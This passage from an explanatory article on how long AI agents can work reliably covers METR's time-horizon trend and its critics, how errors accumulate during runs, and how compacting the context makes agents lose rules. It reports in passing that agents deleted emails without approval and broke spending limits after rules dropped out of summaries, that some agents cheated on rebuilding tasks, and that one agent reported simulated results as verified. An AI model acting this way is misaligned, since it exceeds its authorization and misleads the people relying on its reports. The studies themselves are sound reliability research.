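METR agrees with most of this description. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their own set. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In a study from METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, software maintainers reviewed code changes written by agents and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. These findings support Witkin's view that the horizons overstate what agents can do in a job. They don't show that the growth is an illusion, since agents could do only one-hour tasks of this artificial kind in 2025 and can now do 27-hour ones.

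Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, whom he calls METR's peers. METR has responded to such criticism by saying that the people it timed are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That answers doubts about their ability, but it doesn't show that they are typical of the people who would otherwise do the work. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the objection matters a lot for the length of any one model's horizon but much less for the growth rate.

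Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* days after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks 50% success is a low bar when unreliability is the technology's main problem. He argued that Mythos would have plenty of room to improve if METR demanded 80% or 95% success, in reply to others who worried that the model had "broken" the chart by completing nearly all of METR's tasks.

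METR publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same rate as the 50% ones. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend but doesn't measure them. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result, because even a perfect agent can't reach 99% if the scoring program is wrong on 1 task in 50.

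Extending the fitted curve gives a sense of how much the success rate matters. For a model with a 27-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, it implies:

| Success rate | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 95% | 54 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last two rows go well beyond what METR has tested, and the other models of how failures accumulate in the next section give different results. But Marcus is right that a long 50% horizon is compatible with frequent failures on short tasks. How much this matters depends on how easy the work is to check. An agent that succeeds half the time can try again if a test immediately shows whether its program works, but an agent that sends half its invoices to the wrong customers is useless.

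Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software, which METR accepts, and that even there it leaves out the engineer's job of overseeing a project for months or years. He adds that much of the recent progress may have come from better harnesses and added tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. The source of the improvement matters for predictions, since the easy gains from better harnesses may run out at a different time from those from larger models, but it doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to use an agent, because the agent includes its harness.

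Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, had already answered some of these criticisms in METR's *Time horizon limitations*, published in January 2026. Kwa still believes the core results but thinks many people overstate their precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The critics and METR agree on this, and disagree mainly about how much one can infer about real work from a fast and steady trend on artificial tasks.

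### Extending the trend to months and years

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to a target takes log₂(target / 27) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach the target. A work-month, for example, takes log₂(167 / 27) = 2.6 doublings. The rows for 80% success assume that the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon.

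| Target | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One work-month, 80% success | 4.9 | 18 months | 35 months |
| One work-year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| One work-year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |

Counting from November 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a work-month in the second half of 2027 at the current, faster pace and around the middle of 2028 at the old, slower one. It would reach a work-year in late 2028 at the current pace or in 2030 at the old one. These dates are calculated by extending each pace and are not a forecast. Uncertainty about the pace matters more than uncertainty about today's horizon. If the true horizon today is half of 27 hours, each date is one doubling later, or 3.6 months at the current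 pace, whereas a return to the old pace would delay the work-year by 21 months.

The data so far also fit trends of different shapes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several such trends to METR's results from before the November update. With a constant doubling time, the average date for a one-month horizon was September 2028. Two curves with accelerating doublings gave January 2028 and November 2027. METR found that an exponential trend fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

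The trend will continue at its present rate only if developers keep finding improvements as quickly as they have since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after the January update, attributes the faster pace to a rapid increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Companies could raise spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The analysis predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the spending has become a large part. The doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, so there is little sign of a slowdown yet.

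AI's help with AI research could offset a slowdown. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it isn't confident of that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning well.

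Longer tasks would also have to be similar in kind to shorter ones. On tasks of one to 27 hours, an agent can usually test its work as it goes and keep the important facts in its context window or a few notes. Month-long tasks may require more learning and more decisions that can't be tested for weeks. If these demands grow faster than agents improve, the trend will slow even while progress on shorter tasks continues. If long projects mostly divide into pieces of a few weeks, as Cotra suspects, the trend could speed up.

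METR would need month-long tasks to find out which happens. Timing three people on each of ten such tasks would take about 5,000 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail. Estimating the human times, as METR already did for most of its eight-hour tasks, would take less work, but the reported horizons would then depend increasingly on guesses.

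## How errors build up during a run

METR's curve shows how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks give the agent more chances to make a mistake. How those mistakes combine also affects how much we can trust an agent on short tasks that need near-perfect reliability, which METR doesn't measure.

### Independent errors

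Suppose a task has *N* steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, it completes the task with probability *p*ᴺ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The horizon at success rate *s* is the number of steps at which *p*ᴺ falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
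|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that short tests can therefore show slowing progress while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. For example, if an agent starts at 99% accuracy and its horizon doubles every 3.6 months, its accuracy rises by half a percentage point during the first doubling, a quarter of a point during the second and an eighth during the third.

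Any fixed error rate eventually ruins a long enough task, so the same arithmetic has also led some people to be pessimistic about language models. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But the error rate has been falling from one model to the next, and agents can correct some of their mistakes.

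The formula is also useful as a baseline. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time when it does them separately. The formula predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something besides the number of steps is making the long task harder. The later repairs may be harder in themselves, or the agent's earlier work may be interfering with them.

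ChainSWE, a test that Peng and colleagues cite, separates these two possibilities. It contains 100 chains of bugs, each from a single software project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the failures on later bugs in a chain were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code, so their errors were not independent.

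### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

Code that already contains a mistake is harder to work on, so the ChainSWE result might be due mostly to the code rather than the model. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

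Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so mistakes carried forward from earlier turns can't alone explain the fall. It could have come from the growing length of the model's record of its own answers or from the mistakes in that record. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

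Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, although very large models mostly avoided this loss. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the record, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A likely reason is that models learn to predict how a text continues, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

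The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, so they worked through each turn almost as if it were the first. Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, while large models that answered without reasoning failed when given more than six numbers.

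Later work shows that reasoning doesn't always help this much. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong attempts at a problem and asked them to check the attempts before solving it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. With one wrong attempt at competition maths problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B lost 27 to 38 points, while GPT-5 lost at most about 6 and Gemini 3 Pro about 4. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong didn't remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were still similar in structure to the wrong one.

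The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the running-sum test, a model needs only the latest total and can ignore how it got there. When a model sees a wrong attempt at the problem it is solving, it may follow the same approach even after rejecting the answer. An agent debugging a program is closer to the second case because its record contains its own failed fixes.

Two other controlled tests found that earlier errors can lead to later ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how much of a model's long answer was correct so far and found that errors made the rest less accurate, separately from the effect of length. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can mislead models even on questions they would otherwise answer confidently.

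A single error rate for the whole run can also hide large differences between parts of a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, number each one and flag duplicates. Its error rate on duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some later duplicates repeated records from much further back. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval secretly added 10 to one of its numbers, it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the correct number before each message fixed the count within two steps.

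It is less clear how often self-conditioning happens in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three popular agent tests and judged that 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled it. These are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find an alternative.

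### Constant and declining hazard rates

METR's data include how long tasks take humans but don divide the tasks into steps. The equivalent of the error rate per step is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human time, given no failure so far. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. The 50% horizon would then work like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

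This model fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one number to estimate instead of two. Ord took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. But the people METR timed didn't follow the same pattern. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of tasks lasting 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than a fifth.

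Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by fitting a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for failures whose rate changes over time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but not lower values of *k*. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong, and he put *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents.

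On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the exponent in the formula is 4 to the power *k*. That is 4 for a constant hazard, 2.3 for a *k* of 0.6 and 1.67 for a *k* of 0.37, which gives success rates of 6%, 20% and 31%. On tasks shorter than the horizon the order reverses:

| Model | Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
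|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 1.4 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 1 second |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 | 77% | 23% | 8 minutes |

The last column varies so much because all the data come from the middle of the curve. The Weibull with a *k* of 0.6 and METR's logistic curve differ by only about 3 percentage points at a quarter of the horizon and at four times the horizon, but their 99% horizons differ almost sixfold. Ord gives a bigger gap, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The data can't show which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, each fitted better for seven of the 14 models. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, while METR has a few hundred.

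The choice of curve changes forecasts by more than a year. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months under a constant hazard and about 37 months under a Weibull distribution with a *k* of 0.6.

### Does the hazard fall within a run?

METR's data don't show whether the hazard falls during a task, because they compare different tasks of different lengths, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern as a falling hazard. If the hazard did fall, an agent that got through the first few days of a long project would become safer to rely on.

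Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step of an easy task and a 20% chance at each step of a hard one. If it starts 100 tasks of each kind, about 21 of the 200 (10.5%) fail at the first step. After ten steps, about 90 easy tasks and 11 hard ones remain, and about 3% of these fail at the next step. The average failure rate has fallen by more than two-thirds, although the agent is no more reliable on either kind of task.

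Ord raised this possibility in 2025. METR's results for GPT-5 are good evidence of such a mix, because the model always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents that use websites. After five rounds of attempts at about 380 tasks, 158 remained unsolved and only 14 still counted as easy.

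In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't show that the hazard falls within tasks, however much data goes into it. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce the whole curve. METR's 80% horizons are typically about a fifth of its 50% horizons.

Repeated runs of the same task are a better test. If the hazard within each task is constant, two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of the same risk. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, two successes on the one-hour task should be less likely than one success on the two-hour task, because the agent must get through the riskier early part twice.

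Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's first data release, runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. This result was less clear in the second release. It held for three of the five strong models with enough data from different batches, and it disappeared in a separate check that used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If long tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture, the hazard could seem to rise when it doesn't.

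Together with the step-by-step experiments, in which accuracy stayed level or fell, this gives little reason to expect an agent to become more reliable partway through a task. A 20% success rate at four times the horizon more likely means that the agent can do some kinds of long task quite reliably and almost never succeeds at others.

### Recovering from errors

The formula *p*ᴺ treats every mistake as fatal, but agents often notice a failed test and fix the cause. A simple model of recovery has three rates per step. An agent whose work is sound makes an error at rate *q*. While the error remains, the agent corrects it at rate *r*, or it becomes fatal at rate *b*, for example because the agent has built too much on top of it. The share of errors that become fatal is *b*/(*b* + *r*), so if errors are rare:

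failure per step ≈ *q* × *b* / (*b* + *r*)

If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and never recovers, its 50% horizon is 69 steps. If *r* is four times *b*, the agent corrects four errors in five, so the failure rate falls to 0.2% and the horizon grows about fivefold, to 346 steps. Correcting nine in ten would double the horizon again, as would halving the number of errors. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a more detailed model of this type to records of agents' runs. The model represents a run as a series of jumps between working states that ends in either success or fatal failure, and is used to calculate the chance of success.

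Recovering from errors at a constant rate makes failure less likely on tasks of every length, but it doesn't make the hazard fall during a task. The hazard rises from near zero, because errors take time to become fatal, and then levels off. Hamilton interprets the lower *k* for people as a sign that they correct errors better. Better correction would lower *k* only if people also improved as the task went on, perhaps because they came to understand it. A mix of skilled and unskilled people, or of easy and hard tasks, would also lower *k*.

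How often an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on whether anything reveals it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to find by rereading. In the accounts example, the wrong opening stock figure passed its only check, so the agent had almost no chance of correcting it before the year end. Even a clear error message doesn't guarantee a sensible response. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool in about 47% of cases, whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

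### Where failed runs go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs in which agents used a computer's command line to work on 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a description of each run, and two people then read the run and decided its final labels. The models date from 2025 and failed two-thirds of the time, so newer ones would fail less often and perhaps differently.

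In the 1,184 failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7. Half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, but visible signs of trouble typically appeared only around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place and found out only at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

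Early errors are little evidence of a falling hazard, because a constant one would produce much the same pattern. The deciding error came at step 12 on average. If the chance of such an error were the same at every step, the median would be about step 8, close to the 7 that Zhao and colleagues observed.

Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so making errors didn't distinguish these runs from failed ones. Signs of error were about equally common in both groups, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, versus 12 for failed attempts. In failed runs, agents wasted the most steps repeatedly repairing something that wasn't causing the problem. Misusing or failing to check available information caused 58% of the deciding errors,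 and a lack of knowledge or skill caused a third.

A smaller study of teams of agents found the same neglect of evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six systems, mostly on research questions. In the main group of 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief.

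Claude, another language model, did all the annotation in this study, and nobody has yet checked its labels against a second reading by people. In 59% of the 88 runs, the step it chose was within one step of the one that people had earlier marked as decisive, though the two labels have slightly different meanings. Claude also knew that each run had failed, which made contrary evidence easier to spot than it was for the agents. The sample can't show how often agents recover, because it contains only failures. If an agent had fully removed its error, the run would probably have succeeded and Wang and colleagues would not have included it.

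The agents didn't cause all of the failures. One of the two collections that the study drew on had 58 hand-built runs, and in 26 of them the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had produced.

In the study's assessment, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have saved the run in 35 of the 95 cases. In 56 of the others, the agent would have made the same mistake again because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

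## Keeping track of work that outgrows the context window

An agent's record of a task grows with every step, because the harness adds each tool call and its result to the context. On a long enough task, the record outgrows even a window of a million tokens, and the harness has to leave something out. It can make sense to shorten the record well before then, because a long context costs more to process and can make the model less accurate.

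### What rereading costs

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness sends it the whole record again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and 2 million at step 1,000. Over *n* steps that each add *a* tokens, the total is:

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

An agent that rereads its full record at each of 1,000 steps processes about a billion tokens, even if the record contains only 2 million by the end. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. If the harness keeps the context within 100,000 tokens, the model processes at most 100 million, a tenth as much. Real agents also process far more text than they produce. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one set of coding tasks.

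Caching makes rereading much cheaper. The provider stores its processed version of the text and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 per million tokens from the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary price to store text for five minutes. At those prices, the input for the 1,000 steps would cost:

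| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the full record | $8,000 | $220 |
| Holding the context at 100,000 tokens | $800 | $40, plus the cost of shortening the record |

The first row is hypothetical because the record would overflow a million-token window after step 500. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of cached text in September. Anthropic still charges 10% of the input price for cached text on many models, and at that rate the $220 would be about $820.

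The cache works only up to the first word that has changed. If the harness deletes a paragraph near the start of a 100,000-token context, the provider has to process and store nearly all of it again, which costs about $1.00 instead of the usual $0.02 per step for rereading it from the cache. The survey *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a shorter context can be more expensive than a longer one if shortening it destroys the cache.

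### Why accuracy can fall before the window is full

The longer a context gets, the more irrelevant text it contains, which makes it harder for the model to find what it needs. Much of this text in an agent's record is misleading, such as old versions of a file and fixes that failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes coding agents that increasingly reread files and repeated tool calls that had failed as their conversations grew.

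Older models lost a lot of accuracy when the answer was in the middle of a long input. The *Context Compression* survey describes a test of models such as GPT-3.5 on questions about 20 documents. Accuracy was about 75% when the answer was in the first document and 55% when it was in the tenth. In 2025 the company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and all of them got worse as the input grew, even at 50,000 tokens in a million-token window.

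Models tested in 2026 vary widely in how well they handle long inputs. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Including lengths above 128,000 tokens lowered a model's overall score by 24% on average, by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for the worst model. Some of the drop occurred because the test cut out the middle of inputs that were too long for a model's context window. The drop also depends on the task. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving specific passages fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at learning from examples in the prompt.

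Newer models' scores fall less as the context grows. Agentpedia lists Anthropic's results on GraphWalks, a test in which a model follows links through a large network. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at a million, while the later Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4. Adding text that has little to do with the task can have almost no effect on accuracy. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of a set of puzzles with 99,000 tokens in its context. With about 790,000 tokens, most of them other puzzles, it solved 42.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

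For agents, the number of steps may matter more than the length of the record. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length with a normal record, a shortened one or one padded with extra text. Each time the task length doubled, the odds of success fell by 36% with the normal record, 33% with the padded one and 50% with the shortened one. Padding lowered success overall, but only crude shortening made it decline faster as tasks got longer. A harness that cuts the record to protect accuracy can therefore reduce accuracy.

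### Four ways to shorten the record

| Method | What goes in | What stays in the context | What the agent can lose | How the loss shows up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The whole record, with a request to summarise it | The summary | Exact details, reasons for decisions, rules not in current use | The agent investigates the same thing again or breaks a limit |
| Selective removal | The record and a rule for what to delete | The remaining parts, word for word | Old tool results, reasoning or plans | The agent rereads a file or retries a failed fix |
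| Working notes | Whatever the agent writes to a file | The file's location, and the notes when the agent opens them | Anything it didn't write down | The agent contradicts an unrecorded decision or trusts an outdated note |
| Retrieval | The full record, in a searchable store | Passages that match a search | Passages that the search misses | The agent acts as if a document didn't exist |

Harnesses often combine these methods. Anthropic uses both compaction and notes in its coding agent, Claude Code.

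Compaction is usually the default. When the context reaches a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the window, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far. It then starts a fresh context with the system message (the standing instructions that accompany every call), the summary and a request to continue. The *Context Compression* survey cites a session in which compaction reduced 132,000 tokens to 2,300.

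*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* argues that if a harness compacts only when the window is nearly full, outdated and mistaken text stays in the model's context for many steps. If it compacts at fixed intervals, it may do so halfway through a piece of work and delete facts the agent still needs.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from their behaviour and training small language models. They varied the threshold that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and, on average, at most twice at the highest. The threshold made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored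 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

The quality of the summary also mattered for some models. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

Salle and colleagues used only three papers and two programs, and they argue that tasks like these make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal never changes and the agent's work is in files it can reopen. In the accounts example, the agent could reopen the ledger after any number of compactions, but it would lose the owner's promise to let a customer pay in instalments if any summary left it out.

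Chance also makes the damage from compaction hard to measure, because an agent may fail afterward for unrelated reasons. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) reduces this problem by using only tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts. It then compacts the record of a successful run partway through.

### How summaries lose rules

A summary meant to keep the work going will naturally cover the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. It may leave out a ban on doing something, because the ban may not seem relevant until the agent is about to do it.

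In the program-rebuilding tasks, Salle and colleagues told agents not to copy the original program, use the internet or build a wrapper around the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness prompted the model to keep constraints. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that is left out once rarely returns. Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they began before writing their first summary, so forgetting the rules can't explain why they started.

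The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows an instruction after compaction replaces earlier context with a summary. They asked an agent built on the small open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, they told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the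 summary kept the instruction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found nearly the same pattern across seven models. Agents never broke a rule while the full record was in view, but did so in 30% of runs after one compaction. In a subset of these tests, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary had dropped it and in none when the summary had kept it. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without it, and the agent broke the rule 60% of the time. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to zero.

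After compaction, violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models learn many of those norms in training, so they don't need a reminder in the context.

These tests probably exaggerate how often the best models forget rules in normal use. Chen deliberately made the summaries short, and cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of instructions survived on average, but they mostly tested small models. Still, Salle and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 lost about one rule in six at each compaction, a rate far too high for rules such as payment limits.

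The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. Chen had the harness copy them back into the context after each compaction, which used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and keep a separate list of constraints, which preserved more than 90% of them. But the small model reads only users' messages, so it would miss a limit the agent found in a contract.

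### Removal, notes and retrieval

Tool results are the most obvious thing to remove. The *Context Compression* survey cites a study in which they made up about 84% of a coding agent's average turn. Salle and colleagues tested a version in which the harness keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool results and replaces older ones with a short marker. The harness still keeps the tool's name and the agent's request, so the agent can see that it opened a file and can open it again. This did about as well as ordinary compaction. It is less safe when the agent can't recover a result by repeating the call, for example because a web page has changed.

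Reasoning is harder to recover than a file. When the harness deleted earlier reasoning before making a summary, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though the other two models did no worse. Deleting the oldest text first is similarly risky. *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) points out that agents write plans early and rely on them for many steps, so this method removes the plans first, and the agent continues without the reasons for what it is doing.

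An agent can avoid this problem by writing its plan to a file and rereading it. In the accounts example, a useful note might be "Instalments agreed in March. Send no reminders before December." The file would preserve that wording whatever happened to the context. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes.

Saving everything doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Salle and colleagues had the harness write the full record to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary, so the agent could in principle look up anything the summary left out. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better on the papers than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent won't search the file unless it suspects that the summary is missing something. Notes can also carry knowledge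 from one task to the next, which raises separate problems of learning.

In retrieval, the harness searches the stored record for passages related to the current step and adds them to the context. This works well when the answer is in a few passages that resemble the search terms. A search for "overdue invoice" might miss a message in which the owner wrote "give them until Christmas". Neither summaries nor a few retrieved passages are enough when almost every line matters. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent using compaction that scored 70.5 on a set of research questions but only 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on nearly the whole input.

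### Eighty-nine tasks in one session

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, designed a more careful form of selective removal. The agent divides its work into blocks as it goes and labels each one as exploration (such as reading files) or action (such as editing them). For each action, it also names the exploration that the action relied on. When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, the harness:

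1. Picks the oldest finished action block, because its results are already saved in files.
2. Removes long outputs such as search results, then smaller tool results and finally the whole block, stopping as soon as the context is short enough.
3. Turns to exploration blocks only when no action blocks are left to remove, and never removes one while an action that relied on it remains.

The harness never removes the user's messages, so it can't lose the user's rules in this way. It also doesn't write summaries, so it can't add false statements to the record.

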